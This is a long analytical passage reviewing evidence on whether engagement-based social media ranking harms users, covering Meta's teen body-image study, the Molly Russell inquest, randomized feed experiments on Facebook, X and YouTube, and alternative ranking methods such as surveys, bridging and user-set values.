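The 2025 experiment included only adults and treated each platform as a whole. Another internal Meta study looked at what teenagers saw on Instagram. Reuters obtained the study in October 2025, and Deccan Chronicle published the Reuters report as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually reviewed a sample of the posts each teenager had seen over three months.

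Posts that displayed or judged bodies, or that dealt with disordered eating, made up 10.5 per cent of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad had seen, and 3.3 per cent of what the others had seen. A broader category of troubling posts, which also included risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, made up 27 per cent for those who often felt bad and 13.6 per cent for the others. If all the teenagers viewed about the same number of posts, those who often felt bad were a fifth of the sample but accounted for about 43 per cent of all views of posts about bodies or disordered eating.

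The loop would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of cause, since teenagers who already felt bad might seek out such posts. The study also doesn't separate recommended posts from posts by accounts the teenagers followed. In the small model, if a teenager looked at such posts 1.5 times as long, their share of the posts the teenager saw would rise from 3.3 to 10.3 per cent in three weeks. Lingering slightly longer could therefore account for the whole gap, even if the posts made nobody feel worse.

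Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She noted that much of what people consume on social media comes from the feed rather than from searches. Meta's spokesman called the study proof of the company's commitment to understanding young people, and said that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers see on Instagram since July 2025.

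Meta's researchers also found that the company's screening tools, which it had built to catch breaches of its rules, could not detect 98.5 per cent of the sensitive posts. This did not surprise the researchers, because Meta had only recently begun work on an algorithm to detect posts of this kind. A ranking model, however, can learn that a certain group of users lingers on a certain group of posts without any label for what the posts contain. A company can therefore deliver this material accurately to the people who dwell on it, even when it cannot find the material to remove it.

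### Audits and an inquest

An audit with test accounts can rule out one alternative explanation, that a person's mood or earlier activity led the service to recommend more troubling posts. Researchers open an account, have it follow or linger on chosen posts, and record what the service recommends. The account has no mood and only the history they gave it, so any increase must come from the system's response to what the account did.

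Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, produced with the campaign group Reset, found that Instagram recommended accounts full of images of underweight women to users who showed an interest in getting thin. Many of those accounts openly promoted anorexia and bulimia. Molly Rose Foundation's *New research exposes tech giants amplification of content promoting suicide* reaches a similar conclusion about self-harm and suicide content on Instagram, TikTok and Pinterest. On TikTok, some of the most viewed posts of this kind had more than a million views and likes. Both findings come from advocacy groups, including the foundation, which is a suicide prevention charity that campaigns for stricter rules.

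Audits with test accounts provide evidence for the middle step of the loop, in which showing interest in a topic leads the recommender to show more of it. They can't show how many real people behave like the test accounts, or whether the recommendations make people depressed.

The foundation is named after Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl who died in November 2017. The inquest into her death, which ended in September 2022, remains the most detailed public examination of what recommended content may have done to one person. Malay Mail (2023) reports that Molly had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in the six months before she died. Of these, 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, which is about one in eight, or 11 to 12 a day.

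In October 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, sent his findings to the government and the companies in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*. He found that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. The platforms' algorithms had sometimes produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which she had not requested. Some of the material romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged people from talking to others who might have helped. He concluded that the material had probably worsened her condition and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

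Giving evidence, Meta executive Elizabeth Lagone said she believed posts that the family regarded as encouraging suicide were safe, while Pinterest executive Judson Hoffman accepted that his site had not been safe when Molly used it, according to STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'*.

Walker's finding that the systems supplied some posts Molly hadn't asked for is more relevant to ranking than the count of 2,100, which covers the posts she responded to, however they reached her. She was already ill, so her illness may have led her to the posts, and the posts may also have contributed to her illness. A "more than minimal" contribution to her death does not mean that she would have lived without them. An inquest can examine one life far more closely than any survey, but it can't show how often such cases occur.

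### The case for doubt

Sceptics first point out that the correlations are small. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, analysed three surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Researchers can define "well-being" and "technology use" in thousands of defensible ways, so they could try several and pick the most alarming result. To avoid this, Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis with a very large number of these definitions and examined the full range of results. Technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, and regularly eating potatoes had a nearly as negative association with well-being.

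Even a correlation of that size may not mean that technology causes harm. The psychologist Candice Odgers made this point in *The great rewiring* (2024), her *Nature* review of Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, which blames smartphones and social media for a decline in young people's mental health. Odgers argued that many researchers had looked for large effects and found small, mixed ones. Studies that followed young people over time suggested that those who already had mental health problems went on to use social media more, or differently. She also worried that blaming social media would distract from other causes, such as poverty and violence.

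Averages also include people whom social media helps, such as a gay teenager in a small town or someone with a rare illness who may know nobody offline with the same condition. Taking the platform away could leave them lonelier. As in the two-selves model, even a feed that serves them badly may be better than none.

In *Underestimating Digital Media Harm* (2020), Twenge, Haidt and colleagues objected that Orben and Przybylski's analysis had mixed social media with television and other screen activities, and that the associations are stronger for girls and for social media in particular. Haidt also argues that comparing individuals misses effects on a whole group, because a girl who quits alone still has friends who spend their evenings online. The college study, in which the platform reached nearly everyone on campus, found a larger effect than the 2025 Facebook experiment (0.085 against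 0.060). But this gap is weak evidence for Haidt's view, because the college study also had younger participants, a different platform and different questions.

Reverse causation can hide a real harm behind a correlation near zero, or produce a larger correlation where there is no harm. Allcott and colleagues checked what they would have concluded from their own data without the experiment, either by comparing heavy and light users or by following the same people over time. These estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign.

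The distress loop combines two claims, that people who are already unhappy look longer at certain posts and that the additional posts they are then shown deepen their distress. Sceptics who find reverse causation, with distress leading to heavier or different use, have supported the first claim. They are right that the second has much weaker support.

The evidence on isolated users is mixed. Students who lived off campus, and so had less contact with campus life, fared worse when Facebook arrived, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it had mainly relieved loneliness. But those students could see which parties they were missing, so the finding may not apply to a teenager who uses a platform to find distant strangers with the same illness.

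### How a small average can hide a large harm

An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that leaving Facebook helps everyone very slightly. It could also mean that 6 people in 100 improve by a full standard deviation and the rest do not change, or that 10 improve and 4 get worse by that much. These cases call for different responses.

The share of variation explained can mislead in the same way. Suppose that 500 of a school's 1,000 pupils use social media heavily, and that this seriously harms 25 of them, lowering their well-being by a full standard deviation. Heavy users would then average only 0.05 standard deviations below light users, and use would explain about 0.06 per cent of the variation in well-being, far less than Orben and Przybylski's upper limit.

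Even the largest experiment would not detect rarer harms. The margin of error around the 2025 Facebook estimate was about ±0.03 standard deviations. If the platform caused a serious harm of one standard deviation to 1 user in 200, the average would shift by only 0.005 standard deviations, which is too little to detect.

The direct evidence conflicts on whether the harm is concentrated among certain people. The 2020 experiment found that leaving Facebook helped people more if they had felt worse beforehand, and the college study found larger effects among students at higher risk of mental illness. But the 2025 experiment, which had many more participants, found no significant difference between people whose emotional state was better or worse at the start. Its participants were adult volunteers, and it compared only those above and below the median, so it provides little information about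 severely depressed 14-year-olds.

Meta could test this more directly. It already knows how to identify teenagers who often feel bad about their bodies, and it could stop using viewing time on body-related posts to rank the feeds of a random half of them. If the posts deepen the distress, fewer teenagers in that half than in the other should report feeling bad some months later. Detecting a fall from 50 to 45 per cent would take about 1,600 teenagers in each group, and nobody would see more of these posts than they do today. The main obstacle is that Meta would first need tools to recognise the posts.

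## What happened when the ranking was changed

The most direct way to measure a ranking's effects is to give a randomly chosen group of users a different one and leave the rest of the platform unchanged. Unhappy people are then as likely to land in one group as in the other, so reverse causation can't explain a later difference between the groups. The deactivation experiments had the same advantage, but they took away friends' messages and photographs along with the ranking.

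There are three ways to run such a test. The platform can assign users to different rankings itself, as in an ordinary A/B test. If it offers a choice of feeds, researchers can pay people to change the setting. Otherwise, participants can install a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear on the screen. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi et al., 2024) explains how to do this with little delay and without the platform's involvement.

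### What a random test leaves out

A test of this kind measures what happens to a few thousand people when their feeds change and everyone else's stay the same. It may also end before those people have adjusted to the new ranking. Some experiments last only days, but Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust.

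A small test also gives the people who write posts no reason to change what they write. Suppose an angry commentator reaches a million people a day, and an experiment hides his posts from 1,000 of them. He loses 0.1% of his audience and carries on as before. If the platform made the same change for everyone, he would have to write differently or lose most of his readers.

Some effects may appear only when everyone's feed changes, because a participant with a calmer feed still receives replies and reshares from people who have the old one. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes a study in which minimal changes to how content was sorted affected both how polarised groups became and how accurately they judged reality.

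Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their experiment, partly because less polarised users share posts that are less polarising. That is plausible, but publishers learned to exploit rankings based on clicks and would probably learn to exploit a new one too, so an experiment could also overstate the effect of a platform-wide change.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

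During the 2020 American presidential election, Meta let outside academics work with its researchers to test its rankings. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some users to a chronological feed instead of the usual one for three months. The sample included more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform studied.

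Guess and colleagues found that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active there. These people saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. The researchers detected no difference in polarisation, political knowledge or other attitudes.

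Time spent fell, as one would expect if ranking raises engagement. On Facebook, the algorithm showed people more uncivil content than the chronological feed did, but less content from untrustworthy sources, so the change in content doesn't fit a simple contrast between a harmful algorithm and a harmless chronological order.

Other experiments in the same collaboration also did not change attitudes. The Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, covers two of them. One showed users fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and the other showed them fewer reshared posts. Garcia (2023) wrote in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that the results showed the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by changing feeds.

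A dispute followed over which algorithm the researchers had tested. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for emergency changes to Facebook's ranking after the election. According to University College Dublin, Meta introduced 63 of these "break glass" changes from around the start of November 2020. The changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent, and Facebook reversed them in March 2021.

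The timing matters because the changes made the ranked feed look better than it usually was. Suppose the ordinary ranking showed a user 100 untrustworthy posts a month and a chronological feed showed 110, or 10 per cent more. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's total to 76, the same chronological feed would show 45 per cent more than the ranked feed.

The criticism therefore weakens any claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protected people from misinformation. It weakens the null result on attitudes less, although that result also applies to a ranking Facebook used only temporarily.

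### Switching X's ranking on and off

Switching a ranking off may not change people's views even if the ranking once shaped them, because its influence may outlast it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this in the experiment on X mentioned earlier. It ran for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 American users completed it.

At the start, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two and paid them to stay on it, so some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. The table shows the effects of switching, in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

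| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects of switching on were statistically significant. Views changed on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The change seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, with little movement among Democrats.

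If the effects were symmetrical, switching the algorithm off would have moved views by about −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gauthier and colleagues found a probable explanation in the accounts people followed. Users who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in whichever feed they used. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it led her to, which may also be why switching Facebook users to a chronological feed changed so little.

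This is stronger evidence of drift than a survey of opinions alone, because following an account is an action and changes what people see later.

Only 1,206 people had chosen the chronological feed, and they were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news than the other participants. The results held when the researchers weighted the two groups to match on characteristics like these, but weighting cannot match them on traits nobody measured, such as a wish for control.

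Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11 per cent of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 27 per cent in the chronological feed, while political activists and entertainment accounts both had a larger share in the algorithmic feed. X has since changed its ranking, so these figures describe the platform as it was in 2023.

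### Moving the most hostile posts

A ranked feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, so swapping them can't show which kind of post caused an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved only posts expressing partisan animosity. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 American presidential campaign and used a browser extension to rearrange their algorithmic feeds.

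*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw at the start.

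After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group, and the changes lasted a week.

| Difference from the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the week (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
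| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Adding hostile posts and removing them had effects of about the same size, although far fewer posts were added than removed. A small amount of extra hostility may have a disproportionate effect, or the added posts may have been unusually potent because the researchers picked ones that suited the reader's own politics.

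Participants reported their anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed. When they looked back over the whole week, their answers showed no significant difference in how often they had felt these emotions. The effect on mood therefore seems to have been brief. A hedonist would still count half an hour of greater anger as a loss of well-being if it recurred every evening, but it is far milder than depression.

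Participants' expectations are less of a problem here than in the deactivation experiments, because 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

Neither change had a significant effect on visits, likes, reposts or time spent, so a company comparing the calmer and angrier feeds on those measures, with a sample this small, would have had no reason to prefer either. People who saw added hostile posts did repost 1.07 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 per cent in their control group. That half of the study had only 529 people, so the gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, a company running an ordinary A/B test on millions of users would detect it and have a reason to show more hostile posts.

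An outside researcher quoted by the science journalist Simon Makin said the effects might fade or build up over time. The tool also works only in a browser, and most people scroll on their phones.

### Five new rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the competition Stray and colleagues organised, addressed the question of duration by running for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. It covered Facebook, Reddit and X at once and included 9,386 American adults. Research teams entered designs for new rankings, and the organisers picked three and added two of their own.

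One ranking moved constructive posts up, and a second also moved toxic ones down. A third added news from reliable outlets. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of each party, and a fifth replaced them with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

Taken together, the new rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. People had rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other on a scale from 0 to 100, and the gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The researchers compare this with the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades.

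The evidence for this effect on polarisation is fairly weak. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The effect is about 2.3 times its standard error, which passes that threshold but falls short of the roughly 2.8 needed under a strict correction for ten outcomes. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result on X, which makes the effect more credible.

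A stronger result, at about 3.2 standard errors, was that participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The questions asked whether they had made a meaningful connection in the past two weeks, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they thought bad for the world. The decline came mainly from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Both bring in posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and news can be depressing.

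Adding news to people's feeds also did not make them better informed. The survey showed participants five recent headlines, some of which the researchers had altered to be false, and asked which events had really happened. People who had received extra news from reliable outlets for months did no better than the control group, although their polarisation fell by 0.044 standard deviations.

Daily time fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The increase on X shows that its existing ranking wasn't maximising viewing time, though it may still have been maximising X's own score, which combines many predicted actions. The result suggests that some platforms could reduce polarisation without losing traffic.

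Extra time doesn't necessarily mean users are better off, because someone whose feed has become less interesting may scroll further to find what she came for, as people do with poor search results. The survey result combines experiences across the three platforms, so it can't show whether this happened on X.

The experiment changed rankings only in desktop browsers, so participants still saw the ordinary rankings on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that people with new rankings dropped out at a higher rate than the control group.

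Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that a different redesign, which made the feed more varied, showed people less toxic political content, seemingly without reducing their enjoyment of the platform. *It's the algorithm*, a large comparative field study of remedies for misinformation, concludes that researchers and platforms have put too much effort into informing users and too little into changing what the algorithm shows them.

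### What YouTube viewers would have chosen anyway

A man who watches extreme political videos every night may do so because YouTube recommends them or because he looks for them himself. Comparing two rankings doesn't show how much each contributes. To separate the two, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*, used automated accounts that imitated real people.

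Several bots first watched the same videos as a particular person, so that YouTube would treat them the same way. One bot then continued with the videos he went on to watch, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion. The difference between the first bot and the others estimates the effect of his own choices.

On average, the bots that only followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users had. The difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's sidebar stopped favouring partisan ones after about 30 videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, viewing has mostly reflected people's preferences. Budak and colleagues likewise call it a misperception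 that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content.

The bot experiment can't show where those preferences came from. The bots copied the histories of people who had already used YouTube, perhaps for years, so earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that the method counts as the user's own. The experiment on X found that this kind of influence can persist.

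Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on opinions more directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Nearly 9,000 people used a video site built to resemble YouTube, with either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slant had little effect on participants' policy views. But most exposures were short, and Stray and colleagues warn that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to real ones.

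In *Nudging the recommendation algorithm increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2023), Haroon and colleagues played balanced news videos in the background on real users' accounts. YouTube then recommended more news, and the users watched more of it. Recommendations can therefore change what people watch, even if they don't usually push viewers towards extremes.

### What the results mean for the argument

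The argument at the start has four premises: (1) the system selects whatever it predicts will raise a measure of behaviour, (2) that measure isn't well-being, (3) the two can diverge, and (4) nothing else in the loop corrects the divergence.

| What changed | What moved | What did not detectably move | Bearing on the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | Time spent fell; untrustworthy content rose; incivility fell on Facebook | Polarisation, political knowledge | Supports premise 1 |
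| X's algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | Engagement, political views, accounts followed | Polarisation, well-being | Supports premises 1 and 3 |
| X's algorithm switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | The mix of posts in the feed | Engagement, political views, well-being | Suggests that influence can outlast the ranking (premise 3) |
| Hostile posts moved down or added on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | Warmth towards the other party; anger and sadness while scrolling | Emotions over the week; visits, likes and reposts | Supports premise 2, since feelings changed and engagement did not |
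| Five new rankings on three platforms (Stray and colleagues) | Polarisation, time spent, reported experiences | Well-being, news knowledge | Qualifies premise 1, since time on X rose |
| Bots following only YouTube's recommendations (Hosseinmardi and colleagues) | Partisan viewing fell | Not applicable | Weakens premise 3 for partisan videos |

None of the experiments tests premise 4, because researchers made the changes from outside the loop. Facebook's emergency measures are more relevant, because they show that an operator can reduce a harm when it decides to and can later reverse that decision.

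Neither of the live experiments that measured well-being found that a new ranking changed it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so an improvement as large as the 0.06 from leaving Facebook is unlikely. But its rankings aimed to reduce political hostility and did not change the feeds on people's phones. On X, switching the algorithm on lowered well-being by an estimated 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.07, so the data are consistent with anything from no harm to a harm of 0.10. All these experiments studied adults, and none changed how a feed ranks posts about dieting or self-harm.

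## Ranking by something other than engagement

The researchers in those experiments re-ranked feeds without changing the platforms' own objectives. A platform can change its objective directly, usually by adding a term to its scoring formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies do this, drawing on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms. The paper often doesn't name the platform, so outsiders can't check everything the participants reported.

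### Predicting what people would say

The most direct addition is a survey that asks a small random sample of users about a post they have just seen, for example whether they want more like it. Few people answer, so engineers train a model to predict how any user would answer about any post, just as they already predict likes. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using such surveys.

The quarrel, the friend's news and the careful explanation show what a survey term can do. Suppose answers run from −1 (much less of this) to 1 (much more), and the platform adds five times the predicted answer to each post's score:

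| Post | Engagement score | Predicted survey value | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Friend's news | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Careful explanation | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The quarrel drops from first to last, but the ranking depends on the survey weight. The friend's news overtakes the quarrel once the weight exceeds about 1.7, and the explanation overtakes it at 2.5. The explanation ranks first only if the weight is above 6.7.

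The predicted values are close to zero because models of this kind are not very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow bell curves, such a model picks the post a user would rate higher of two random posts about 56% of the time. That is still useful over a whole feed, because showing only the 10% of posts with the highest predictions would raise the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for a perfect model.

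Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system for recommending short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model then estimates the probability of a high rating, mostly from the behaviour that the main ranking model already predicts. When this small model labels a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agrees 63.2 per cent of the time, up from 48.3 per cent with the company's earlier rules. In tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent and engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

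These figures are Meta's own, and they show that a platform can add a survey term without losing engagement. They are weaker evidence that viewers benefit, because the survey question is about interests. The man with the diet videos, for example, would rate them five out of five. The improved ratings also come from the same survey that the model learned to predict, so they are evidence that the system hit its target. Showing whether viewers were better off would require a different measure.

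Surveys can capture things about people's tastes that their behaviour doesn't reveal, at least for films. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people predicted their own film ratings better than recommender systems did. Engineers who work on video feeds have drawn a similar conclusion. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trains a ranking model on both plentiful behavioural data and scarce questionnaire answers, and *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses questionnaire answers as an approximate truth for measuring bias in behavioural signals.

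The quality of the approximation depends on which question users are asked. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found "worth your time" a low bar, since nearly everyone chose 4 or 5 out of 5. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

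### Classifiers for quality and harm

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) collected cases of companies that changed their recommenders to serve some value, and found that most followed the same steps. Designers noticed and named a problem, had people label examples of it, trained a classifier (a model that sorts posts into categories, such as abusive or not abusive) on the labels, and used it to adjust the ranking. Facebook and the news app Flipboard did this with clickbait, because simple measures such as time spent on a page had caught only some of it.

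Other companies tried to promote something good. Spotify defined a playlist as fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity. Researchers at Telefónica tested a health app that matched suggestions to personality, for example by recommending social activities to extroverts, and found a meaningful improvement in well-being. This is one of the few cases with a measured benefit, but people open a health app to feel better, which is not why they open most feeds.

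A platform can lower the scores of harmful posts by subtracting a penalty or multiplying by a number below 1. Suppose a classifier gives the quarrel an 80 per cent chance of being abusive, and the platform cuts a post's score by half that percentage. The quarrel's score falls by 40 per cent, from 0.65 to 0.39, which puts it just behind the friend's news at 0.40. The explanation stays last at 0.20. To raise it, the platform would need to measure good quality as well. LinkedIn, for instance, predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice.

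When a classifier looks for something rare, many of the items it flags are mistakes. If 1 post in 100 is abusive, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, only about 15 per cent of the posts it flags are abusive. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues warn that models of toxic language can also make mistakes that depend on people's race and gender.

Some posts are harmful only in large quantities. Most people can watch one diet video without harm, but an endless stream of them may hurt someone with an eating disorder. The 2022 survey by Stray and colleagues describes a method by Singh and colleagues (2021) for such cases. It measures the proportion of "unhealthy" items seen by the most heavily exposed users and penalises the recommender for that figure instead of the average. This could weaken the distress loop, but only if the company has a classifier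 that recognises these posts.

### Retention, and how long a test lasts

Retention measures whether people keep coming back, for example by counting daily users. It is hard to put into the score of a single post, because whether someone returns next month depends on everything she sees in the meantime. Companies mostly use it at other levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four:

| Level | What it decides | Typical measures |
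|---|---|---|
| Company or team goals | What staff work towards | Daily users, revenue, views of rule-breaking posts |
| Comparison over 6–12 months | Whether a team's changes have worked | Views, daily users and quality, compared with users who did not get the changes |
| Launch test over 1–2 weeks | Whether to release a change | Clicks, views, quality |
| Scoring formula | The order of posts | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

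A launch test lasting a fortnight can favour worse content, even when better content would increase use in the long run. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than the comparison group's. Facebook did the reverse, giving some users a ranking with fewer quality terms. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4 per cent more views, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

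Engineers can know that retention matters without knowing which weights would maximise it. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations of weights. Existing data are more plentiful, but users who comment a lot differ from other users in many ways, and those differences, rather than the commenting itself, may be why they return. The workshop participants mostly agreed that actions involving effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, predict future visits better than likes do.

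In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a Meta platform how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The answers were better predictors of whether people returned the next day than engagement or survey questions about interests or time well spent. Adding predicted answers to the ranking improved retention and engagement in a 14-day experiment.

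The paper's subtitle uses the phrase "Long-Term User Value", but a return the next day is neither long-term nor necessarily valuable. A lonely user could truthfully answer "very likely" even if they keep coming back and feel worse for it.

### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people who usually disagree both value. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which reports a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, ranked statements by a version called max-min agreement. If *a*(*g*, *s*) is the share of group *g* that approves of statement *s*, then

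score(*s*) = the smallest *a*(*g*, *s*) across all groups *g*

and the statement with the highest score comes first. Suppose that 80 per cent of one party's supporters and 10 per cent of the other's approve of the quarrel, while 42 and 40 per cent approve of the explanation. The quarrel has the higher average approval, 45 to 41 per cent. But its bridging score is 10 per cent and the explanation's is 40, so the explanation wins.

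Some evidence suggests that this picks out better posts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that those with a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those that only one side engaged with. These comments were more helpful and respectful, and bullying ones drew less engagement.

The method's weakness is that it gives each group a veto. An accurate report of corruption in one party may win little approval from that party's supporters and rank below a bland post that offends nobody. Rankings also depend on which groups the method counts. If both parties share a prejudice against a minority that isn't counted as a group, a post expressing that prejudice can rank highly. Approval from both parties also doesn't show that a post is good for the person reading it, since both sides may enjoy the same photographs of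 very thin models.

New posts also have no record of approval. One ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge therefore used a language model to estimate how far average Republicans and average Democrats would each find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". Only posts that scored at least 3 for both groups qualified. Stray and colleagues did not systematically validate these estimates, and approval was itself a proxy for mutual understanding.

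### Letting users choose the values

A platform could let people set the ranking weights themselves instead of inferring what they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* does this with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which include caring, achievement, tradition and power. The language model GPT-4o rates how strongly each post supports each value, from 0 (not at all) to 6, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. A post's score is again a weighted sum, with these ratings in place of predicted actions. Posts with equal scores keep their order from the platform's feed.

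Suppose she weights caring at 1, achievement at 0.5 and power at −1. If the quarrel rates 4 on power, it scores −4. The friend's news, with 4 on achievement and 1 on caring, scores 3. If the careful explanation of the tax rules expresses none of these values, it scores 0 and ranks below any post that expresses even slight caring. The method can therefore push useful but neutral posts down the feed. In the trials, re-ranking raised the overall strength of value expressions because value-laden posts moved up.

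The researchers first checked the language model against 4,562 posts, each labelled by at least four people. Its ratings differed from the human average by 0.95 points, slightly less than the 1.07 points by which an individual rater typically differed from the others.

They then tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by values. In the first study, 141 American users filled in a questionnaire on their values. Each then saw four pairs of feeds built from their own X posts, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they held strongly, and had to say which was which. Participants were right 76.1 per cent of the time. About 37 per cent of them got all four pairs right, compared with the 6 per cent expected from guessing. Participants recognised feeds ranked by caring 90 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance with "respect", meaning not upsetting others.

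In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their own feeds 63.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 72.6 per cent among those who changed a single slider and 61.5 per cent among those who changed more. The results were similar when the alternative was a randomly shuffled feed, so people were not merely recognising X's usual order. Participants who could move all 19 sliders mostly set them in line with their personal values, although the average correlation was a moderate 0.39.

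Being able to recognise a feed shows only that the sliders do roughly what users intend. Each person used them in one session, so nobody knows whether people would keep such a feed or feel better for it. Users might also shut out every value they dislike, so the researchers suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual prevalence, or mixing in posts that express opposing values but are widely appreciated.

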